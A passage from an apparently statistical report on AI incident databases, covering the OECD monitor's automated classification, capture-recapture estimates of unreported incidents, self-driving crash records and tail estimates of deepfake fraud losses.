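The volume-Gini ranks the ten categories in exactly the reverse order of the direct AIH score. The distance-Gini does the same, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. In these data, a high concentration index is nearly equivalent to a low average rating.

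Giudici and colleagues warn that higher values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", more frequent harm, more victims or greater importance to society. But they suggest that the categories at the top of their ranking may deserve closer examination when people decide which harms to reduce first. An organisation that followed the ranking alone would begin with environmental damage, where the tracker has found one incident rated above negligible, and leave malicious content until last, although its direct ratings are the highest on average. This criticism applies less to physical harm. Most incidents involve no injury, which keeps its average low, but the few that do can be fatal. Neither the average nor the concentration index reflects how many people died.

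## The OECD monitor and the measurement of harm through news

The AIID can grow only as fast as its editors work. The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (the OECD monitor) avoids this limit by using software to find entries in news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, opened the monitor to the public in 2023. By late November 2026 it held about 19,400 entries, more than ten times as many as the AIID had in September. A larger collection should contain more of the rare, very harmful events that an analyst needs to estimate a tail, but this depends on what the software counts as an incident and what it records about the harm.

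### What the OECD counts

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's five categories, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
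| Serious incident | An incident that causes a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| Hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident |
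| Serious hazard | A hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

The OECD counts financial losses as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. It classes near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID can record them as incidents.

The categories have no threshold in money, and their only threshold in lives is that a single death makes an incident serious. Whether an event is a disaster depends on who suffers it, since a loss that overwhelms a small town may be manageable for a capital city. Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. The phrase "series of events" allows many small incidents to add up to a serious one, so an analyst could create a very large event by combining small ones, or remove it by separating them.

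### From news article to entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, groups articles about the same event and tags each event with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters the AI-related events using the platform's summaries, discarding those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

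The same two models then classify every article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two out of three articles are labelled hazards, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the country, the kind of harm and the people affected. The software gives it three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

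The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. The model writes the summary and other details when the entry first appears, which is usually too early to know the full harm. If an auditor calculates the loss six months later, the original entry will probably not change, and news of the audit may create a new one. A scandal that lasts for years can therefore be recorded as several moderate events, which makes the tail of the severity distribution look thinner than it is.

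The software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The methodology page gives two different averages for how many become entries each day, 10 and 30, so the models must reject 97% to 99% of the events. If they wrongly accepted 1% of the unrelated events, they would add about ten false entries a day, which equals the lower average for all entries. The OECD's description of the method does not include error rates for these models.

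The OECD published error rates for the system that ran before November 2024. According to its *Event Registry data*, 89% of the events that the old model identified as incidents in a test were real incidents, and the model found 90% of the real incidents. A second model read the sentence that mentioned the incident and the next two, then assigned one of four harm levels: death, serious but non-fatal physical injury, non-physical or very minor harm, or hazard. It chose the right level 76% of the time and the right type of harm 57% of the time.

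Even without errors, those levels would reveal little about the most severe harms. A crash that killed one person had the same rating as one that killed three hundred, and a billion-dollar fraud had the same rating as a bruise. The current system provides less detail. In June 2026, the severity line on entries in the OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, read only "AI incident" or "AI hazard", even for the death of a 13-year-old girl. By October the line had disappeared. Entries still have a tag for physical harm involving death, but the model also gives it to hazards, such as Dutch plans to invest in unmanned weapons, so counting the tags does not give the number of fatal incidents.

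### What the counts include

The monitor's time series has a break at November 2024, because the earlier system used a broader definition that included events in which an AI system merely departed from its expected performance. The OECD is now reclassifying the older entries with the current method, so the totals for earlier years depend on when someone downloads them.

The monitor's treatment of hazards has also changed. In June 2026 its hazards included a camera system that helps German lifeguards notice drowning swimmers and a student app for predicting forest fires. By October, the explanations attached to entries mentioned a separate class for beneficial uses, which the methodology page does not describe. If the monitor no longer counts such systems as hazards, the number of hazards will fall even if AI has become no safer.

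*AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, Help Net Security's account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives 435 OECD incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and a recent monthly average above 300. The AIID recorded 362 in all of 2025. The OECD's public total, which includes hazards, rose from about 16,133 on 29 June 2026 to about 18,579 on 22 October. OECD's *AIM* showed about 19,438 on 27 November, an average increase of about 665 a month since 29 June.

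Hazards could explain why the monthly figure appears to have doubled. Of the 49 newest entries on those three dates, 23 were hazards. If the same share held throughout, about 350 of the 665 monthly entries would be incidents, which is only slightly more than the earlier average if that average excluded hazards. This calculation is rough because the 49 entries cover only a few days and the OECD may have added older events in the same months.

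Many of the monitor's hazards are statements about the future. In November they included a bank's forecast of job losses, a German regulator's warning about cyberattacks and a speech by the Pope about military AI. The AIID requires a specific event, so it would normally not count any of these as incidents. Some entries that the monitor classifies as incidents might not qualify either. One concerns the software company SAP, which was considering at least 10,000 layoffs as it reorganised around AI. Another concerns Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres, which damaged AI systems among other things but were not caused by AI.

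The monitor can also count one event twice or many events as one. In October, the OECD page listed the discovery of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, as an incident on one day and a hazard on the next. According to the first entry, state-backed hackers had used AI tools for attacks, but according to the second, nobody had reported a breach. In November, a single entry covered more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, which it attributed to AI-driven hacking.

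*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) shows how much the databases can differ on one subject. In August 2024, when the OECD monitor still used its old method, Ledford found 600 entries in it from the previous 19 months that concerned workers in the United States. He also searched the AIID by keyword, without limiting the country or period, and found 57 incidents in which AI had affected people's work. About 35% of the OECD entries were future threats, and removing them leaves about 390. The remaining gap is partly because Ledford read the AIID reports and excluded those not clearly about the workplace, but accepted the monitor's automatic labels.

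The growing number of entries is also weak evidence that AI is doing more harm. The monitor's developers at the OECD found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable, and the public page shows a decline in that share. Journalists may just be writing more about AI. However, a stable share doesn't show that AI use is as safe as before, because AI news may grow faster or slower than exposure to AI.

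### The number of articles as a measure of severity

The monitor does not record amounts of harm, so an analysts might use the number of articles about an incident instead. Article counts are available for every entry, span a wide range and, unlike rating levels, work in the Hill estimator. The OECD describes a news event, a group of articles about the same story, as "a measure of news impact". How well article counts can substitute for amounts of harm depends on how closely news impact follows harm.

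News coverage and harm are related, as the source counts from Iraq and the foreign coverage of disasters showed. But events in Iraq with 15 or more victims had only about four and a half times as many sources as single killings, so coverage grew much more slowly than harm.

When coverage doesn't grow in proportion to harm, article counts have a different tail exponent from harm. Suppose an incident of size x receives n = c·x^γ articles, where c is a constant and γ (gamma) measures how quickly coverage grows with harm. If harm follows a power law with exponent α, the number of articles follows one with exponent α/γ. The Iraqi averages suggest a γ of about 0.5. If the true α were 1.2, the article counts would have an exponent of 2.4, and the top 1% of incidents would account for 46% of the harm but only 7% of the articles.

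An analyst who knew γ could correct for this by multiplying the tail exponent of the article counts by γ. The correction fails if some stories attract enormous coverage for reasons other than harm. This can be modelled by multiplying each incident's article count by a newsworthiness factor that is independent of the incident's size. If this factor follows a power law with an exponent below α/γ, it alone determines the tail exponent of the article counts. With a newsworthiness exponent of 1.5 and a γ of 0.5, for example, every α above 0.75 would give article counts a tail exponent of 1.5. The estimate would then reflect newsworthiness rather than harm, and even a perfect count of articles would not show whether harm has a finite mean.

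Fame is an obvious source of such variation. One June entry concerns the Brazilian actress Paolla Oliveira, who said that people frequently target her with fake images and that many other women and girls in Brazil suffer the same abuse. Most of those other cases probably never reached a newspaper. Country also matters, because a country with many news outlets can produce more articles about the same harm, especially when the outlets reprint a news agency's text. Language matters too, since the old system processed English articles, which put incidents covered only in other languages at a disadvantage.

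Coverage changes over time because journalists prefer new stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. A theme's share can fall because the harm has become less common or because journalists have lost interest.

The number of articles also depends on how a database collects them. Ledford's 600 OECD entries had 6,744 articles, or about 11 each, while the AIID averaged about five reports per incident at the same date. The monitor gathers articles automatically but stops after a few days, whereas the AIID relies on people to submit them and can add reports years later. A slow investigation with one important article a month may therefore look minor in the monitor but substantial in the AIID.

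A direct test would take incidents with a known death toll or financial loss and compare the logarithm of the loss with the logarithm of the article count. The slope would estimate γ, and the scatter around it would show how much coverage depends on other things. The incidents would have to be of the same kind and from the same country and year, or the slope could reflect differences between news markets. The AIID's reports could supply the articles but often not the losses. Until someone measures γ, article counts are more useful for studying which incidents receive attention than for estimating how much harm they did.

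### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch and see what share is marked.

Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 400, and 100 are on both. List B therefore contains a third of the incidents on list A. If B found incidents independently of A, it should also contain about a third of all incidents, which puts the total at 1,200:

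N̂ = n_A · n_B / m = 300 × 400 / 100 = 1,200.

Here n_A and n_B are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents they share. The two lists together contain 600 different incidents, so by this estimate another 600 are missing from both. Chance variation in the overlap gives a 95% interval of roughly 1,030 to 1,360 for the total number of incidents.

The interval assumes that both lists use the same definition and that the analyst has matched them correctly. If the analyst missed 20 of the shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,500. If 100 entries on list B were forecasts or layoffs that list A excludes by rule, only 300 entries on B would be comparable and the estimate would fall to 900. Anyone using the OECD monitor would first have to remove hazards and duplicates.

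A harder problem is that AI incident databases find events through the same news. Suppose 2,400 incidents happened but only half received any coverage, and each database found its entries independently within that half. The formula would still give 1,200, because it estimates how many incidents the databases could have found. The other 1,200 could not appear in either database, so they don't affect the overlap.

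Copying lowers the estimate further. In the example, suppose the editors of list B copied 50 of the shared incidents from list A. Without copying, B would have had 350 incidents and the overlap would have been 50, which gives an estimated total of 2,100. Editors who read the same newspapers produce a similar effect, even if they never look at another database.

Large incidents create another dependence, because both databases are likely to find them. An analyst can reduce the resulting error by making a separate estimate for each level of severity. The invented figures below split the same two lists into large and small incidents.

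| Incidents | List A | List B | On both lists | Estimated total | Share on at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 90 | 72 | 100 | 98% |
| Small | 220 | 310 | 28 | 2,436 | 21% |
| Sum of separate estimates | 300 | 400 | 100 | 2,536 | 24% |
| Single estimate for all | 300 | 400 | 100 | 1,200 | 50% |

The single estimate misses more than half the total because large incidents account for most of the overlap between the two lists, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The separate estimates also correct the severity distribution, lowering the share of large incidents from 16% of those listed to 4% of the estimated total.

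The last column gives the estimated reporting probability at each size. If the large incidents were typically a hundred times the size of the small ones, β would be about 0.34, but two levels are too few to check whether the relationship holds at other sizes.

Separate estimates cannot count large harms that everyone involved has concealed. Each list may also have only five or six incidents at the highest severity level, so one disputed match would change the result considerably. With three lists, an analyst can model the dependence between each pair, but must still assume something about the incidents missing from all three. A list drawn from sources other than news would help more. The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor, and these could serve as separate lists if the monitor recorded each entry's source.

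### Overlap between the databases

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is a third public collection that researchers often use. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined it with the AIID and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They excluded the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

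The figure of 499 is for the combined list, so it doesn't show the overlap on its own. An analyst could find the number of shared incidents by applying the same selection to each database separately, adding the two counts and subtracting 499. The capture-recapture formula would then give a total, but splitting that total by severity would require new ratings. When reports did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues classified the incident by its worst-case outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm.

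Ledford's counts give only an upper limit on the overlap between the AIID and the OECD monitor. At most 57 of the 600 OECD entries about American workers (under 10%) could match his AIID incidents. The real number is probably lower because his AIID set includes incidents from other countries and earlier years.

An analyst could estimate the overlap by drawing 200 OECD incidents from 2025 at random, discarding any that fall outside the AIID's definition, and searching the AIID for the rest. If all 200 qualified and 20 were in the AIID, its estimated coverage would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. Dividing the AIID's 362 incidents for that year by 10% would give an estimate of about 3,600 incidents that reached the news. A second sample, of fatal incidents only, would show whether the AIID covers those more completely.

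## Self-driving cars, where an official record exists

Comparing one news-based list with another cannot reveal incidents that never reached the news. Self-driving car companies, however, must report crashes whether or not a journalist hears of them. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The companies must also report how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode, which provides a measure of exposure that other AI incidents lack.

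### Crash counts in the AIID and in California

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Californian record to check how well the AIID tracks the frequency of crashes. Its AIID data cover 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, with 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. The paper compares the number of incidents each month with the number of collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. It gives the overlap between the two records as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74.

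The AIID had at most four incidents in any of these months, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means the counts rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means no linear relationship. With 74 or 85 months of data, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.34, which rules out a strong relationship. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, and the correlation never exceeded 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

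They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and its recent trend. They adapted these phases from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The AIID and the Californian record gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, barely above chance. Agreement could not have exceeded 46%, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months received the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which never applied to California because companies reported at least one collision there every month.

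The two records differ most clearly over Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. After Cruise suspended operations, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, incidents became slightly but not significantly more frequent over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage.

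Month-to-month changes in the AIID are therefore almost useless for tracking changes in the number of crashes. The AIID also includes only a small share of crashes. Companies filed 793 collision reports in the Californian data, while the AIID has 75 incidents from all locations. Unless single entries cover several collisions, the AIID includes fewer than a tenth of those reported in California.

The longer trends are harder to interpret. Mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024, a period in which the AIID count was flat. The number of AIID incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month (p = 0.274), but a trend at least that steep would appear in more than a quarter of samples even if the underlying rate were constant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, based on 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles. The incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only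 from California, so this is not a true crash rate.

Over the full 128 months, a regression suited to small counts shows the expected AIID count rising by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007), or about 3.5-fold in total. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the same period. If so, AIID incidents per mile fell by more than 95%. Safer cars could explain this fall, but so could a drop in the chance that an incident is reported. For example, a Google car's collision with a bus made the news in February 2016, but a similar collision today might not.

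### What the severity ratings miss

The comparison counts each collision once, whether the car scratched a bumper or killed someone, so it does not test whether the AIID gives the right severity distribution. If the AIID held every serious crash and no minor ones, it would be an excellent source for studying the tail, but its monthly counts could have almost no correlation with California's, since minor crashes make up most of the total. A direct test would be to search the AIID for each of the 793 collisions and calculate the share it contains at each level of harm, which would measure the reporting probability.

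Abraham and colleagues examined severity within the AIID by weighting each incident according to an existing rating and adding up the weights for each month.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Almost all incidents (96%) were rated negligible or minor. The weighted total rose by 0.011 points a month (p = 0.078), a trend that Abraham and colleagues call only marginally significant. They infer from it that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact even if their number is stable.

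Only one of the three substantial incidents, the Cruise case, was a crash involving a driverless car. The paper dates it to January 2023 in its severity analysis and to October elsewhere. The others were a 2017 incident in which the navigation app Waze was involved in routing during a wildfire, and 2021 allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

The three substantial incidents do not include two well-known fatal crashes, one that killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in May 2016 and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Both must therefore be rated negligible or minor, with a weight of at most 3. Abraham and colleagues note that no fatal crash is rated severe and explain that the ratings come from a field about national security, which probably reflects regulatory or social impact more than injury. On the scale behind the MIT tracker's ratings,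 a single death is enough for "substantial".

Both crashes happened in the first half of the period, so giving them more weight lowers the slope of the trend. If each had a weight of 50 instead of 3 and all the other ratings stayed the same, the slope would fall from 0.011 to about −0.005 points a month, turning the apparent rise in severity into a slight decline. Other fatal crashes might also need new ratings, so the corrected direction is uncertain, but the published trend is not good evidence that vehicle incidents are becoming more severe.

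### Driverless cars and driver assistance

A better severity distribution needs outcomes that are defined the same way for every crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has collected such data since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which applies to named manufacturers and operators. The order distinguishes two technologies. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, is designed to do all the driving within set conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over.

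Companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the outcome meets a threshold. For both technologies, a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user meets the threshold. For automated driving systems, a tow or a certain amount of property damage does too. Level 2 crashes look more severe on average because companies do not have to report the minor ones. An amendment in June 2025 set a minimum amount of damage for reporting the mildest crashes of automated driving systems, so the average severity in their records may also have risen without any change in the crashes themselves.

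The Level 2 reports are less complete as well. Private owners drive most of these cars. Some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others receive data from the car almost immediately. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Combining the reports for the two technologies would mix a nearly complete record of mild and severe crashes with a partial record of more severe ones.

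Neither set of reports includes mileage, so the federal data cannot give a crash rate. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, presented 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a highly automated system was engaged. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* relies on the same reports. Two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries, but without mileage we cannot tell whether 14 is a high number.

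### Crash severity per million miles

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, publishes its mileage alongside the crashes it reports to NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drive most. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles. The numbers in the last column are approximate and are calculated from the published reductions.

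| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

Waymo has an interest in these results, but the crash data come from mandatory reports, outside researchers can download them, and peer-reviewed papers describe the methods, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles of driving. The number of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo counts one only after obtaining the police report and confirming the injury.

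Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes differ in severity as well as frequency. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with about 5.7% for human drivers. Waymo's share is based on only three serious crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.8%. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the difference in severity may also come from reporting. Waymo must report any alleged injury, while the human figures come from police records, which omit many minor injuries. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo used this estimate to raise the human injury rate. Without this correction, the serious share for human drivers would be about 8.3%, and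 Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. To explain the whole difference in severity, police records would have to miss about 80% of human injury crashes, far more than anyone has estimated.

Counts of all crashes are even harder to compare, because Waymo reports very slight contacts and nobody has a reliable count of similar contacts between human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

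Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Human drivers nationally average about one fatal crash per hundred million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about three fatal crashes, and a company with half the national risk could easily have the same number by chance. Waymo's fatal crash rate is therefore still largely unknown.

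The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and quiet rural roads. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 3.56 million vehicles were in injury crashes in 2019, or about 1.1 per million miles, which is less than a third of the rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas. Comparing Waymo with the national average would make its advantage look much smaller than it is.

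### Unreported crashes

Ordinary driving is one of the few fields where researchers have estimated how likely harm is to be reported at several levels of severity. The next table uses Blincoe and colleagues' figures for all types of road in the United States in 2019. The rates assume 3.2 trillion miles of driving, the national total for 2022, which was close to the 2019 total. The first row counts crashes, and the others count people by their worst injury.

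| Outcome | Share known to police | Known to police, per million miles | Corrected, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with damage only | 40% | 1.37 | 3.40 |
| Minor injury | 66% | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Moderate injury | 73% | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Serious injury | 94% | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Severe or critical injury | 100% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Death | 100% | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The correction divides the number of known crashes by the share of crashes that police know about. It raises the total from 2.1 to 4.4 crashes per million miles, and mild crashes account for almost all of the increase. Fatal crashes make up 0.51% of the crashes known to police but 0.24% of the corrected total, so an estimate of how often crashes are fatal would be more than twice as high if it used police data without the correction.

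The 100% figure for severe injuries is an assumption, since Blincoe and colleagues write that virtually all of them are "believed to be" known to police. The estimate for minor crashes is also disputed. In a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes. After weighting, about 30% of crashes had gone unreported, compared with 53% in the later estimate. If 30% is correct, fatal crashes would make up about 0.35% of all crashes.

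The table can also be used to estimate β, which measures how steeply reporting rises with harm. Blincoe and colleagues put the average harm at about $5,000 per vehicle in a damage-only crash and $2 million for a serious injury, including the value of lost quality of life. From the first to the second, harm rises about 390-fold and the probability of reporting rises from 40% to 94%, so β is about 0.14. This is near the lower of the two values from Iraq. An analyst who ignored this rise in reporting would estimate a tail exponent of about 1.06 when the true value was 1.2. Setting the threshold above the level of serious injuries would remove the error.

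β is probably higher for the AIID. It has fewer than a tenth of the collisions reported to California, and most of those are minor. If the AIID contains every fatal crash, β would be at least about 0.3, but this is a rough guide because nobody has matched the two records by severity.

Unreported crashes affect estimates of total harm much less than estimates of crash frequency. They are 53% of all crashes, but Blincoe and colleagues attribute only 13% of the total harm to them. When more severe events are more likely to be reported, a record can miss most events and still include most of the harm. If companies concealed their worst incidents, as managers did in the study of undisclosed cyber-attacks, a record could miss most of the harm even if it included most events.

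Road deaths also show that harm can be concentrated without any single event being very large. About one crash in 420 is fatal, but deaths account for 30% of the estimated $1.37 trillion in harm. A fatal crash killed 1.09 people on average. The harm is concentrated because a death counts for much more than an injury. Blincoe and colleagues value a death at $11.3 million, about 186 times a minor injury. In the weights that Abraham and colleagues used, a severe incident counts only about 17 times as much as a minor one. Excluding lost quality of life, deaths account for 17% of the cost. But a faulty software update could affect an entire fleet at once, and data on individual human drivers cannot represent that kind of event.

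### Expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the technology can draw sound conclusions about risk from the AIID's reports, even though statistical models of its counts fail. This would be especially useful for harms that have no official record, such as deepfakes, the subject of their second case study.

To illustrate the argument, they interpret the vehicle incidents using only the AIID and general knowledge of the industry. They exclude Teslas, because a human was supervising them, and focus on California. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. From the reports, they identify three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival (marked by a crash in June 2022), and Cruise's withdrawal after the pedestrian case in October 2023. They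 think the last two match important changes that a statistical method had found in the monthly data.

The reports contain information that the counts do not. A reader would learn that Cruise had stopped driving, and would not mistake the coverage that followed for an increase in crashes. Reading the reports perhaps helps most with judging severity, since anyone who read about the Uber crash would know that a pedestrian had died, however the database rated its severity. A reader could also separate driverless cars from driver assistance, which the 75 incidents combine.

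The demonstration is weaker as evidence that experts can assess risk. It assumes that cars do not become more dangerous, but whether they do is much of what a safety assessment should find out. The match with the Californian data is also loose. The nearest changes in that series are in December 2021, six months before Cruise's crash, and August 2023, two months before its withdrawal. Abraham and colleagues had access to the official data when they chose their turning points and did not convene an independent panel. They acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

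In a stronger test, several expert panels would read the AIID reports for a period whose official figures they had not seen. Each panel would estimate the number of crashes per million miles and the share that caused an injury, with a range for each. Researchers could then compare the ranges with the official figures to see whether experts can correct for missing reports, and with one another to see how much the estimates depend on who is on the panel.

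## Deepfake fraud and incidents with a known cost

Fraud is one of the few AI harms that can be measured in money, because victims usually know how much they sent. It accounted for 132 of the AIID's 346 incidents for 2025, according to a count by the security news site Cybernews, reported in the technology magazine Voice&Data. In 107 of those cases (81%), the fraudsters used deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or voices that imitate a real person. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of 426 malicious incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

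Few cases have a recorded loss. If they all did, an analyst could apply the Hill estimator to exact amounts instead of rating levels. A loss amount appears only if an editor puts it in the title or summary, or if someone finds it in the attached articles. Voice&Data attributes most of the year's financial losses to deepfakes but gives no total, and it states the loss in only three of the 132 cases.

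### Nine known losses

Those three are a Florida woman who sent $15,000 to scammers using a copy of her daughter's voice, a Florida couple who lost $45,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk, and a British widow who lost about £500,000 to a fake Jason Momoa. *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France* (2025), an entry in the OECD monitor, mentions a woman who lost €830,000 to a fake Brad Pitt. The entry covers online scams across France, so a search for individual incidents could easily miss her case.

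Fraudsters take larger sums from people who control more money. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown deepfake technology* page lists a January 2020 fraud in which fraudsters used a cloned voice to deceive a bank manager in Hong Kong, with a "purported" loss of $35 million. According to the database, the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million in February 2025 to fraudsters who had allegedly cloned the voice of the defence minister. In the best-known case, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

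Two more AIID incidents have a known cost, though neither is a fraud. Chincholikar and Chawla found both costs in company filings (*The AI incident disclosure shadow*, 2026). Zillow, an American property company, took about $304 million in charges to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring cost at Cruise after the robotaxi company suspended operations.

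The table gives all nine losses, with rough dollar conversions for the European cases, and the logarithms used in the Hill estimator at thresholds of $10,000 and $500,000.

| Loss | Dollars | ln(loss / $10,000) | ln(loss / $500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida woman | 15,000 | 0.41 | |
| Florida couple | 45,000 | 1.50 | |
| British widow | 650,000 | 4.17 | 0.26 |
| French woman | 870,000 | 4.47 | 0.55 |
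| Massimo Moratti | 1,000,000 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Arup | 25,600,000 | 7.85 | 3.94 |
| Hong Kong bank manager | 35,000,000 | 8.16 | 4.25 |
| Zillow | 304,000,000 | 10.32 | 6.41 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | 478,000,000 | 10.77 | 6.86 |

At the lower threshold, the logarithms for the seven frauds add up to 31.2, so the estimate of α is 7/31.2, or 0.22. At the higher threshold, five frauds remain and their logarithms add up to 9.69, so the estimate is 5/9.69, or 0.52.

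With so few losses, an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is too crude. A better interval uses the fact that, for an exact power law, 2α times the sum of the logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of losses.

| Losses included | Threshold | k | Estimate of α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds only | $10,000 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
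| Frauds only | $500,000 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.17 to 1.06 |
| All nine | $10,000 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| All nine | $500,000 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.57 |

Only the interval for frauds above $500,000 includes 1, so at face value the losses come from a distribution without a finite mean. But the calculation only illustrates the method and does not estimate the tail of deepfake fraud, because the cases were listed for having made news. Journalists rarely report a $15,000 loss unless the story has a detail like a daughter's cloned voice, whereas a $25 million loss is news anywhere. As explained earlier, this selection lowers the recorded exponent, and nobody knows by how much here.

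The estimate also depends heavily on the threshold and on which incidents are included. Raising the threshold more than doubles it. Leaving out the Hong Kong bank fraud, whose size is only alleged, raises the figure for frauds above $500,000 from 0.52 to 0.73. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) records $14 billion of worldwide cryptocurrency losses as a single incident. If an analyst mistook that total for one fraud, the estimate would fall to 0.30.

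Article counts were a poor measure of severity in these two cases. The AIID has 25 reports on the Moratti fraud and 6 on the Hong Kong one, which was about 35 times as large. The people involved in the Moratti fraud probably explain more of its coverage than the money does. Moratti used to own the football club Inter Milan, and the fraudsters copied the voice of a serving minister.

### What victims report to the FBI

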